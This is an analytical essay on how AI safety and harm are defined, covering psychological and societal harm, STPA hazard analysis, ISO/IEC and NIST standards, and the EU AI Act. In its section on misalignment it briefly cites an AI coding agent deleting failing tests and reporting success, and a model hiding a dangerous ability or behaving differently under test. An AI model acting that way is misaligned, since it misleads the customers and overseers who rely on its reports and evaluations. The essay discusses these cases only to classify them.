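Fearnley and colleagues say that two decades of progress in measuring mental health make psychological harm a better fit for safety assessment than systemic harm. But the psychologist Magda Osman could find no systematic analysis of the concept before her own review, *Psychological harm* (2025). In a later article, *Laws are introduced globally to reduce ‘psychological harm’ online* (2025), she reports that researchers have no standard measure of it. They have 17 tools for cyberbullying alone, and these do not all agree. Some miss people who need psychiatric treatment, and others fail to exclude people who are faking.

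One definition that Osman considers viable comes from another psychologist, Amanda Heath, who describes psychological harm as a sustained drop in stable functioning that reduces wellbeing. An assessor could check for this by comparing people before and after they use a product, which makes it easier to measure than the passing frustration that Fearnley and colleagues want to include. But Heath's definition fits users' experience less well because it excludes that frustration.

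Even Heath doubts that a measure of psychological harm itself is worth developing. In *Commentary on ‘psychological harm’* (2025), she proposes that researchers can measure how susceptible people are to it. A chatbot company could use this measure to decide who needs extra protection, but it would not give an engineer the rate of harm.

The causes of harm are also hard to establish. Jenkins and Ayton (2025), in *Risk and the Regulatory Challenges of Smart Consumer Products*, contrast a teddy bear whose loose eye chokes a child with a baby monitor that a stranger hacks to talk to the child. The teddy bear's maker is plainly at fault, but blame for the monitor is split among the hacker, the default password and the manufacturer. It is harder still to establish what caused depression in someone who talks to a chatbot every night, because the person may already have been ill. Osman suggests borrowing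 from forensic psychologists, who estimate how a person would have fared without the event. Even a single chatbot answer is difficult to judge. In research reported by Stanford (2026), experts often disagreed about answers on mental health, most of all where suicide or self-harm was involved.

Zeelenberg and Kogler (2025), in *A note on psychological harm as a policy instrument*, accept that psychological harm is real and can be severe, but argue that it is so hard to predict in other people that preventing it is virtually impossible. This unpredictability matters less to an engineer than to a therapist. Road designers, for example, cannot predict which drivers will crash, but they can estimate how many will and build a barrier that lowers the number.

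Because psychological harm happens to individuals, researchers could test for it by giving two versions of a chatbot to randomly chosen groups and comparing their anxiety a month later. They cannot run the same experiment on a country's democracy, because there is only one of it. But they can test a lending model for discrimination by submitting the same application many times and changing only the applicant's race, which is probably easier than measuring distress. Habli and colleagues describe a technique for finding rare groups that an image classifier tends to get wrong, so that developers can correct the resulting unfairness.

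Fearnley and colleagues draw a boundary that does not match their reason for drawing it. They class both weakened democracy and discrimination by a particular system as systemic, but their argument about method is strong for the first and weak for the second. A boundary based on what assessors can test would include some discrimination and exclude some psychological harm.

### Narrow harms with wider causes

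An earlier article from York suggests how a narrow definition of harm could leave out fewer problems. In *AI Safety*, Habli and McDermid (2024) keep the list of harms short but let other problems count as causes of those harms. They compare five possible scopes for AI safety using six scenarios, and each scope in their table includes the scenarios above it.

| Scope | What counts | Scenarios added |
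|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Physical and psychological harm to people; physical damage to property and the environment | A driverless car misreads stop signs and crashes |
| Refined | Also unfairness in who suffers those harms | Health screening works less well for patients with dark skin |
| Direct causation | Also other problems that directly cause those harms | A diagnostic tool weakens trust in clinicians' judgement |
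| Comprehensive | Also other problems that contribute indirectly | Fake news erodes trust in regulators; possibly racially biased sentencing and false content about elections |
| Broad | Ethical, legal, social, political and economic harms in their own right | All six |

Habli and McDermid prefer the comprehensive scope. Under it, a false story about a medicines regulator matters to a safety engineer if it leads people to refuse a vaccine and fall ill. They think this scope might overwhelm existing methods, but that the traditional one neglects too much.

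Habli and McDermid's preferred scope still does not easily cover the sentencing system. A defendant who spends five extra years in prison because of race has suffered a serious wrong, but they find it hard to establish a direct link to physical or psychological harm. Their scope also raises the problem of method again. To count fake news as a contributing cause, an engineer has to estimate how many people it will mislead and what they will do next, a kind of estimate that Fearnley and colleagues consider intractable.

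The York researchers have not settled on one answer, although Habli wrote or co-wrote all five of these works. In March 2024 he wanted AI safety to be "both expansive and specific", covering everything from social bias to accidents while relying on specialist methods for physical and psychological harm. Two months later he and McDermid included psychological harm in the traditional scope, whereas *Risk of What?* presents it as an extension. By late 2025 he and Fearnley declined to say whether the wider meaning was progress. They warned that calling everything a safety issue would make the concept useless in practice, but also that a very narrow definition could miss many of AI's real harms.

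### Where misalignment fits

*Risk of What?* ends by separating safe AI, whose developers concentrate on physical and psychological harm, from ethical AI, whose developers must also deal with social, moral, cultural, political and economic harm. Fearnley and colleagues call safe systems a subset of ethical systems, but their reasoning implies the reverse. If a system must be safe to be ethical, and safety alone is not enough, then every ethical system is safe and some safe systems are unethical.

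This split sorts problems by the harm that results, so misalignment is hard to place because it can cause harms of either kind. An AI system is misaligned if it behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend, though nothing in it has broken. If a misaligned system injures a patient, the injury is a safety matter. If a coding agent deletes the tests that its program fails and then reports success, the customer loses money. That is an economic harm, so the problem belongs to ethical AI along with unfair loans, even though an engineer is better placed to fix it. A model that hides a dangerous ability from its testers is harder still to classify, because it has not yet harmed anyone.

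Fearnley and Habli discuss misaligned goals, but as an expansion of safety beyond its engineering meaning. They group the threat of uncontrollable AI with systemic injustice as a new kind of concern. This is odd, because human extinction would be physical harm on the largest possible scale. They point out that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency, which is outside the engineering definition, but the deaths would count as harm under every edition of Guide 51. Their cause would be new, and there are no past cases from which to estimate a probability.

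*The BIG Argument* is clearer about where misalignment fits. Habli and colleagues hold that safety depends on context, so they avoid calling a general-purpose model safe or unsafe before they know how people will use it. But some behaviour is worrying in any context, such as a model hiding what it does during tests or undermining human oversight. They propose that developers first establish with high confidence that a model does not behave in these ways, then assess the safety risk as soon as they know the context. This order makes sense because a model that behaves differently under test would make the evidence for the later assessment unreliable.

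Habli and colleagues don't say how high the confidence must be. They also ask for the absence of the behaviour, whereas engineers normally accept a tolerable rate of failure. Requiring absence may be right for a model that undermines oversight, but it would be a strange rule for the coding agent if it deleted tests once in 10,000 jobs, since a customer who checked its work might reasonably accept that rate.

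## The case for counting societal harm as a safety matter

The York researchers mostly treat discrimination and damage to institutions as matters for AI ethics. Others, including some safety engineers, hold that any serious harm AI does to people or institutions is a safety problem.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank on data and AI, made the political case before the AI summit of November 2023. Its *Mission critical* (2023) calls "AI safety" a contested term with no consensus definition. *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, by institute staff Davies and Birtwistle (2023), had already proposed a broad definition that covers four kinds of harm. Accidental harm comes from systems that fail or act unexpectedly, and their examples include a self-driving car crash and discrimination in sifting job applications. Misuse covers malicious acts such as generating misinformation. Supply chain harm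 comes from making AI, for instance through poor labour practices. Structural harm means changes to social, political and economic systems, such as a market that a few companies control.

Davies and Birtwistle argue that people's view of which harms matter most depends on their position. Deepfake pornography mainly hurts women, and poor labour practices in AI mainly hurt low-income workers in the Global South. If neither group helps to define safety, the people who do may overlook both harms. The institute continues to raise this point, and one of its five tests for a British AI bill is who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

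Their other arguments are weaker. They warned that a definition based on extreme risks would leave every existing AI system outside international governance. That was plausible in 2023, but OpenAI's Astra model has since reached the company's Critical threshold. They also compared AI with food, arguing that food safety includes whether people can afford to eat. Affordability matters a great deal, but food safety inspectors are not responsible for it.

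In the *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson called the technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and argued for a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it. They noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. If so, a company could increase its spending on "safety" while reducing protection for its current users.

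Some people who worry about societal harm still distrust the label "AI safety". At the 2023 summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to communities and institutions. Chen (2023) observed in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that even this speech tied policy firmly to "safe AI".

### Leveson's lessons

*Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, from Chen's research institute, Data & Society, also notes that safety engineering has a long history of studying people and machines together. This approach is central to system safety, the wider discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations.

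One of its leading figures, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that older methods assume accidents start with a failed component. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a counterexample from Washington state. A car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. On ferries, the devices detected movement and disabled the cars, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks could clear the decks. Every device had worked as designed, and no injuries or damage are mentioned, so the example falls outside both the usual causes and the usual harms of functional safety.

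*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a problem of control. For a gas tank, engineers would start with the constraint that the pressure must never exceed a certain value, then look for everything that could break it. If the tank bursts, the cause may be a badly designed valve and, further back, a manager who cut maintenance to meet a production target. Leveson thinks prevention has its broadest effect at the manager's level, because the same pressures cause many different accidents.

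Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies seven lessons from Leveson's work to AI.

| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's application to AI |
|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Police can discriminate while using a model that passes tests for bias |
| Accidents involve the whole system, and a chain of events cannot fully explain them | A Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in 2016, and its design had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods |
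| There may be better ways to understand risk than probabilities | Designers should spell out safety constraints and add fail-safes |
| Operators' errors are a product of their environment | A test driver was looking at a phone when an Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but investigators also criticised Uber's oversight of its drivers |
| Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe | Developers struggle to set reasonable safety requirements for large language models |
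| Systems tend to drift towards higher risk | Audits, accident investigations and reporting systems can reveal the drift |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Staff should be able to report problems without fear |

The policing example shows why testing the model is not enough. Suppose developers adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs pass a fairness test. Officers still decide whom to arrest, and they may keep making more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily. When developers retrain the model on the new arrest records, the bias returns. To find this hazard, a designer has to analyse the police as well as the software.

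Dobbe's most serious case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The authorities used a system that classified families by fraud risk, and wrongly accused more than 26,000 of them. Many went into debt and lost their homes, and some people died by suicide. Under the engineers' usual definition, the suicides would count as harm, but the false accusations and debts would not.

Dobbe analyses the case using four conditions that a controller must meet. It needs a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to act, accurate information about the process it controls, and a model of how its actions affect that process. The Dutch system could act, since it informed decisions about benefits. But it relied on illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family. Dobbe says a model that included those effects would naturally have revealed the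 hazard. He may be right, but he wrote this knowing what had happened, and an analysis from before the scandal would be better evidence.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on studies of Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and other catastrophes to argue that reliable components are not enough to make a system safe.

### How STPA works

Leveson's hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from losses, which it defines much more broadly than Guide 51 defines harm. The STPA handbook's definition, as quoted by the Eclipse Foundation, includes death, injury, property damage, pollution, damage to reputation, leaks of sensitive information and "any other loss that is unacceptable to the stakeholders". An unfair loan refusal therefore counts as a loss if the stakeholders consider it unacceptable. Rising and Leveson (2018) define safety as freedom from "undesired and unplanned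 loss events".

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems: an alert for sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that film-makers use for storyboards. Its analysis of how a company prepares an image generator's training data shows each step of the method.

An analyst first lists the losses. Rismani and colleagues interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. They identified six losses, none of them a physical injury, from what artists and developers said they valued: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation.

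The analyst then draws a boundary around the part of the system that its designers can control, and looks for hazards inside it. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. In this case the boundary ran from choosing the source datasets to finishing the training dataset, and Rismani and colleagues found three hazards within it.

| Hazard in the training dataset | Losses it could cause |
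|---|---|
| Poor-quality pairs of text and image | Creativity, efficiency, quality, reputation |
| Harmful content | Diversity, accessibility, reputation |
| Too little diversity in what the images represent | Creativity, diversity, accessibility, reputation |

The next step is to diagram who controls what. Here, a "responsible ML team" (ML is machine learning) sets requirements for the dataset and its filtering. A product team designs the filters and chooses their thresholds, and an automated filter removes images from the data. Downward arrows show these instructions, and upward arrows show the feedback each controller uses to judge whether its instructions worked.

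The analyst looks for ways each instruction could be unsafe. A controller may fail to give an instruction, give a wrong one, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time. If the responsible ML team sends its filtering requirements late, for example, the product team may already have processed the data with old settings. A filter can also be too strict and remove so much non-English material that the dataset represents fewer cultures. Rismani and colleagues found 22 unsafe control actions across four instructions, and linked missing or late requirements to all three hazards.

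Lastly, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen. The responsible ML team might be late because it has too many reviews to do at once. It might set the wrong requirements because the product team never explained who would use the generator, or because the company has no policy for setting them. Each explanation suggests a remedy, such as a rule that nobody processes the data before the requirements arrive. Rismani and colleagues also noticed that the data scientists sent no feedback to the person responsible for the requirements, and suggested requiring someone to approve the dataset's quality.

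All of these scenarios can happen without any software malfunctioning. For example, a busy team working to a launch deadline can produce a dataset full of harmful images.

### What the study found

Rismani and colleagues conclude that the steps of STPA work for AI with some changes. Analysts have to account for an AI system switching roles. If doctors may ignore the sepsis alert, they are in control and the alert only informs them, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the alert in effect controls them. Analysts also have to repeat the work after an update or retraining, because the model's abilities may have changed.

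They also found that STPA can reveal hazards that a test of the model alone would miss. The sepsis model could score well for accuracy and fairness, and a baby could still die because a doctor misunderstood an alert. With STPA, an analyst can trace such a death to gaps in the data, a badly trained model, a confused doctor, or a combination of these, and so identify who could have prevented it.

The choice of boundary strongly affects which harms an analysis finds. When Rismani and colleagues analysed the insulin device in operation, they found 17 unsafe control actions, none directly related to social or ethical risks. When they analysed the design of its algorithm, they found that training could leave out under-represented patients and lead to ineffective doses for them. An analyst who stopped at the device could have missed a form of discrimination that also causes bodily harm.

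The study shows that STPA can produce a plausible list of societal hazards with modest effort, since the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each part of the image generator analysis. It does not show that the list is complete or that companies using STPA cause less harm. Rismani and colleagues checked their hazards against published research and with experts, not against later events. The general evidence for STPA is also less settled than its supporters sometimes suggest. Leveson and Thomas reported in 2018 that STPA had found every cause that older methods found, and more, in every comparison made, but Leveson wrote in 2026 that scientific evaluations of the new tools were only beginning.

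### Two conceptions of AI safety

STPA broadens the range of harms but still requires an engineering method. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) want to drop that requirement. Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI. Under the Engineering Conception, it belongs to the extent that it applies safety engineering methods, such as identifying hazards and analysing how likely they are.

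The Engineering Conception limits which methods count as AI safety, but not which harms they can address. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this conception in a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who hoped that system safety could unite researchers on ethics with researchers on extreme risks. A hazard analysis of racist image labels would count as AI safety under both conceptions. A philosophical argument about whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power, or a proposal to license models by the computing power used to train them, would count only under the Safety Conception.

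Harding and Kirk-Giannini set two tests for a definition of AI safety. The definition should explain why the work that people already call AI safety belongs to one field, and it should help reduce harm. The Engineering Conception does badly on the first test, because arguments about power-seeking are central to the field and involve no engineering.

For the second test, they imagine a research community that sets its priorities purely by how much harm each project is expected to reduce. They compare it with one that does the same but favours engineering, and conclude that favouring engineering would probably make the community less effective. This is almost true by definition. Real funders have to guess which projects will reduce harm, and they might guess better in a narrow field with shared methods. The argument shows that ignoring non-engineering research has a downside, but not that a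 broader field would do better in practice.

They use the same tests against a third view, the Catastrophic Conception, which limits AI safety to catastrophic harm from future systems. Their best example is that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, the text it learned from. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

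The Safety Conception has its own limits, because it leaves out work on whether a use of power is legitimate and on justice for people whom AI has already harmed. If a city used an accurate AI system to allocate housing without any legal authority, the main objection might be the lack of authority rather than any resulting harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that AI safety research generally assumes that an outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure whether it happens. People often dispute both assumptions when the harm is societal.

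### Assessing societal harm without probabilities

Fearnley and colleagues object that assessing systemic harm requires predicting how whole societies will behave. The image generator analysis suggests a way to avoid this for some harms. A manager can check whether the filtering requirements arrived before the filtering began, and this does not require predicting how a biased dataset will affect a culture.

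Leveson goes further, defining risk by how well controls enforce the safety constraints and leaving out the probability of failure. Leveson and Thomas argue that engineers can calculate this probability only if failures follow a statistical pattern, and that the failures of software and people do not. The main functional safety standard contains a similar concession about programming mistakes. If only harms with a calculable probability counted as safety matters, many injuries caused by software would not qualify, and neither would human extinction, which Davies and Birtwistle list with mass unemployment among the AI harms that are difficult or impossible to prove.

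This answers the claim that nobody can analyse societal harm, but STPA, like the bow-tie diagram, gives no probabilities. Rismani and colleagues record only whether a hazard could cause a loss, not how often or how badly. A company that could afford to fix only three of the 22 unsafe control actions would not learn from the analysis which three to choose. STPA also doesn't set a threshold for when a training dataset is safe enough, whereas the gas tank's engineers could stop adding protection once they had cut the risk to one burst in 5,000 years.

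STPA also cannot settle disagreements about losses. Suppose a company filters a million images, of which 10,000 are harmful. A strict filter removes 95% of the harmful images and 10% of the harmless ones, while a lenient filter removes 70% and 1%. The strict filter catches 2,500 more harmful images but discards 89,100 more harmless ones. An artist may prefer the lenient filter, and a person who appears in one of the harmful images will probably prefer the strict one. STPA identifies both missing harmful images and discarding harmless ones as hazards, but someone still has to decide how much each loss matters.

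The list of losses also depends on whom the analyst consults. Rismani and colleagues analysed a film-maker's use of an image generator and identified a video that spreads false and harmful information as one hazard. They linked it to losses of diversity, accessibility, quality and reputation. The list contains no loss for viewers who believe the false information, although viewers are among the stakeholders. Reputation is the only loss they linked to all nine hazards in their three analyses of image generators. They argue that writing down the losses makes omissions visible and open to challenge. That is true here, but someone has to notice the omission and have enough influence to correct it.

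STPA is also harder to apply where nobody is in control. A company can change the filters on its own image generator, but no company controls the combined effect of all image generators on elections, or a gradual loss of human influence over institutions. Dobbe would extend the analysis to regulators and other levels of society, which makes sense if they have the power to act. He warns that system safety methods "will always redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", and wants vulnerable people to be included in the process. Even then, the participants may want different things, and somebody must have the authority to decide between them.

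## What AI standards and laws took from the engineering definition

Standards committees and legislatures have some authority to decide which losses count as AI risk. Nearly all of their published definitions keep the kinds of damage that engineers count, many add other kinds, and few require a malfunction.

### Standards for AI in safety systems

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, copies the engineering definition most closely. It covers three situations, all of which could arise with the gas tank. An engineer might put a neural network inside the cut-out to detect a dangerous rise in pressure. AI might run the tank's pumps while an ordinary cut-out protects the tank. Or the engineer might use AI to help design a cut-out that contains no AI.

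ISO/IEC TR 5469 takes its main definitions from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 and cites the source beside each one. Its definition of harm still begins with "physical injury", ten years after ISO and IEC removed the word "physical" from Guide 51. In its definitions, risk combines "the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm", and functional safety still depends on protective systems working correctly.

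Correct functioning is harder to define for a model that learned from examples. ISO/IEC list "non-existence of an a priori specification" among the problems of checking such a model, meaning that nobody wrote down in advance what it should do. They also warn that common observations can steer a model away from rarer behaviour that is just as real. Suppose an engineer trains the cut-out's network on 10,000 hours of pressure readings that include only three sudden surges. The network may learn the ordinary hours very well but treat a surge as noise. The tank could then burst even though the network did what it was trained to do.

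An engineer can check the network's predictions for the tank against the known relationship between temperature and pressure. No comparable theory describes what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, and ISO/IEC accept that engineers will find it hard to show that models without such a theory meet functional safety requirements. One remedy they describe is a supervising function that keeps the AI within fixed limits. On the tank, this could be a conventional switch that trips at a set pressure regardless of what the network predicts.

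TR 5469 also has a section on malicious inputs, such as false readings that an attacker feeds to the cut-out. Engineers already knew this security problem, in which an attacker defeats a protective system. The document does not cover someone asking a chatbot how to blow up a gas tank.

TR 5469 contains information but no requirements. ISO/IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to supply them, because existing functional safety standards do not fully cover AI, which, according to Britain's standards body, BSI, makes it difficult for industries to adopt the technology. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as a companion to those standards, so the specification is unlikely to introduce a new idea of harm. The specification also keeps the old boundary between safety and security, since BSI describes it as including general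 considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The work was still unfinished in April 2026, when the comment period closed on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples.

### What NIST means by "safe"

In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Under the framework, a system is safe if, "under defined conditions", it does not endanger people's lives or health, property or the environment. NIST took this definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness. The definition lists essentially the same things to protect as Guide 51.

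The definition places no limit on causes. An AI system that endangers a patient is unsafe whether a component broke or the designers never thought of patients like this one. But the phrase "under defined conditions" is hard to apply to general-purpose AI, because nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot the way a lift maker can list the loads and temperatures in which a lift has to work. A developer could also make a chatbot look safe by defining the conditions narrowly.

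NIST's framework lists safety as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, separate from fairness and privacy, which is roughly the division that Fearnley and colleagues want. But NIST's idea of risk is much wider than its idea of safety, and covers harm to individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. A lending model that discriminates could therefore be safe in NIST's terms and still pose a high risk.

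NIST says safety risks that could seriously injure or kill someone need the most urgent attention, but it takes the other harms seriously too. It advises organisations to stop developing and deploying a system if significant negative impacts are imminent or severe harms are already occurring, which would cover the lending model. This advice has limited force because the framework is voluntary and NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate unless a law or industry rule already sets the limit.

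### Two ideas of risk

Business managers use "risk" differently from safety engineers. ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. A product selling twice as well as its maker expected is a risk in this sense. TR 5469 includes both definitions, labelling the business one "organizational risk" and the engineering one "functional safety risk".

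ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition of the AI risk management guide ISO/IEC 23894, is based on the managers' definition. In it, ISO/IEC acknowledge that their standards define risk in significantly different ways and that this often causes confusion.

The two definitions can protect different people. Suppose the gas tank would burst once every 100 years with a basic cut-out and once every 5,000 years with a better one. Each burst would kill a worker and cost the owner £2 million. The better cut-out prevents 0.01 − 0.0002 = 0.0098 bursts a year, saving the owner an average of £19,600 a year, but it costs £30,000 a year more than the basic one. An owner whose only objective is profit would keep the basic cut-out. An engineer who can tolerate at most one burst every 5,000 years has to fit the better one, because the worker's death is harm regardless of what it costs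 the owner.

The engineers' definition protects fewer people when the system is a lending model. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses loans to 10,000 people, and the bank loses £100 of profit on each. An engineer would find no harm, because nobody was injured. A manager would find a loss of £1 million, and might accept it if the model saved £3 million in staff time. The managers' definition at least counts the mistake, but only as a loss to the bank, and neither definition counts the effect on the applicants.

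ISO/IEC standards have other ways to take the applicants into account. A bank can make fairness one of its objectives, so that unfair refusals become a risk to the bank. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 42001, requires organisations that manage AI to assess its potential consequences for individuals and societies as well as for themselves. It also requires an impact assessment that covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on this assessment and includes a taxonomy of harms and benefits.

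On paper, the management standards cover most of what advocates of a broad definition of harm want. ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to look at how AI interacts with existing patterns in society that affect employment, freedom of expression and human rights. The weakness is that organisations decide for themselves what is acceptable. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation sets its own criteria and its management approves the residual risk, whereas Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to the current values of society. A bank could study the effect on its 10,000 rejected applicants in detail, accept it, and still comply with ISO/IEC 42001 if it broke no law.

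ISO/IEC 42001 also allows an organisation to adopt the definition of risk that its industry uses, and gives Guide 51 as an example. A lift maker could therefore assess risk in terms of injuries and a bank in terms of departures from its business plan, and both could comply with the standard.

### The EU's formula for risk

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the engineers' formula for risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, a web page that reproduces the Act's definitions, risk combines "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". This wording is almost identical to that of TR 5469. But none of the 68 definitions in Article 3 is of harm, and the engineers' version is narrow because of how it defines harm.

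The Act's other provisions give harm a much broader meaning. One of its recitals, which are introductory paragraphs explaining the law's purpose, mentions "physical, psychological, societal or economic harm". Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The bank's model would pose a risk under the Act if it refused people because of their ethnicity, even if nobody's health suffered.

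The broader meaning makes the formula harder to use. Engineers can estimate how often a tank will burst and how many people will die. A provider can probably estimate how often a lending model will discriminate, but it has no accepted scale for rating the severity of each case or for comparing unlawful refusals with an injury such as a broken arm. The Act requires the provider to judge the residual risk acceptable but does not set an acceptable rate.

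The Act also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, in nearly the same sense as Guide 51. The legislators added misuse that results from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems". That addition isn't needed to cover a child misusing a power tool, but it is needed for an AI purchasing agent, because other companies' agents may negotiate with it in ways nobody planned.

### Where malfunction survives in EU law

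Malfunction still matters in the EU AI Act's rules on products. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device. The original definition of a safety component covered components that fulfil a safety function and those whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property. Engineers who work with IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, would recognise both parts of that definition.

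In July 2026 the EU narrowed this definition through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments. Under the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The legislators explain in a recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, that the old wording risked classifying too many systems as high-risk.

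An AI cut-out on a gas tank clearly meets the new test. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger people. Software that schedules the tank's pumps to save electricity has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if a fault in it could endanger people by overfilling the tank. The amendment therefore moved this part of the Act closer to functional safety.

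The Act has a separate list of high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and policing, that does not depend on malfunction. A hiring model is on the list because of the decisions it influences, even if it works exactly as its designers intended.

From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems in the EU that produce sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick, the bans cover systems designed for this purpose, as well as systems without reasonable safeguards from which people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images. An image generator can therefore be illegal because it follows a malicious user's instructions, without malfunctioning. The bans depart from functional safety in this respect and also in the type of harm, which is mostly to the dignity and mental health of the person pictured.

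### Delayed rules and missing standards

Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The EU moved the date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The European Parliament said the delay was meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support were in place. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* likewise explains that companies need standards to turn legal requirements into everyday procedures.

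Risk management is an example of why the standards are taking so long. In February 2024, the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, adopted ISO/IEC 23894, an existing standard on managing AI risk, without changes. It fits the Act poorly because it concerns uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, while Article 9 concerns danger to other people. The two bodies have therefore been writing a separate standard for the Act, numbered prEN 18228 in draft, which was not ready when the legislators set the new dates.

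The amendments may make drafting harder, because the Commission must now request unified standards that serve both the AI Act and the older product laws. Those laws mainly address injury, while the Act also addresses rights, so a single standard for a medical device would have to cover how its manufacturer handles both wrong doses and biased ones. For machinery, the EU instead reduced the number of AI Act obligations that apply, so a safety law mostly governs AI in machines.

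The AI Act's broad idea of harm will have little legal force in hiring and lending until December 2027. Applicants who suffer discrimination can still use Europe's older equality laws, but the Act does not yet require a bank to assess that risk in advance.

### Incidents and hazards

The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

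- a person's death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" takes health, property and the environment from the engineering definition of harm, and adds infrastructure and rights. Because the definition covers any "incident", the system doesn't have to malfunction. Harm to health has to be serious, but a breach of rights does not. Read literally, the definition would require a provider to report a single discriminatory rejection by a hiring model but not a sprained wrist.

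The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on reporting sought to align the EU's rules wherever possible with those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that tracks AI incidents. The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident covers events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm, so malfunction is one of three possible causes. Its list of harms closely resembles the EU's but adds harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights.

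The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Engineers use the word differently, and count the compressed gas in a tank as a hazard even when nothing goes wrong. If a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to wait until Monday, and his wife takes him to hospital anyway, the OECD would call that a hazard, while an engineer would call it a hazardous event or a near miss. A database of OECD hazards will therefore mostly record things that have already gone wrong, and may contain nothing about a dangerous system that has so far behaved well.

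### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The EU dropped the engineers' formula for the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to these models' most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the European market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from damage to people's health and safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The definition does not mention probability, and its only requirement of scale is that the effects can spread widely through the companies and products that depend on the model.

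*Recital 110* of the EU AI Act describes systemic risk very differently from how Guide 51 defines risk. Its examples include major accidents, but also effects on democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content. It lists misuse, reliability, fairness, security and autonomy among the conditions that influence the risk. An engineer would recognise reliability as a matter of malfunction, but the others mostly belong to other fields.

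In practice the EU has concentrated on a narrower set. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The Code names four systemic risks that every developer who signs its safety chapter must assess:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Models that make attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse |
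| Cyber offence | Models that enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Models that enable the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |

The first three rows mainly concern malicious use, although the first also includes accidents. Loss of control can occur without a malicious person, and the Code lists misalignment as one possible source of it. Discrimination is not one of the four, even though the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to rights and to society, but they have more freedom over risks they must identify themselves than over those the Code names.

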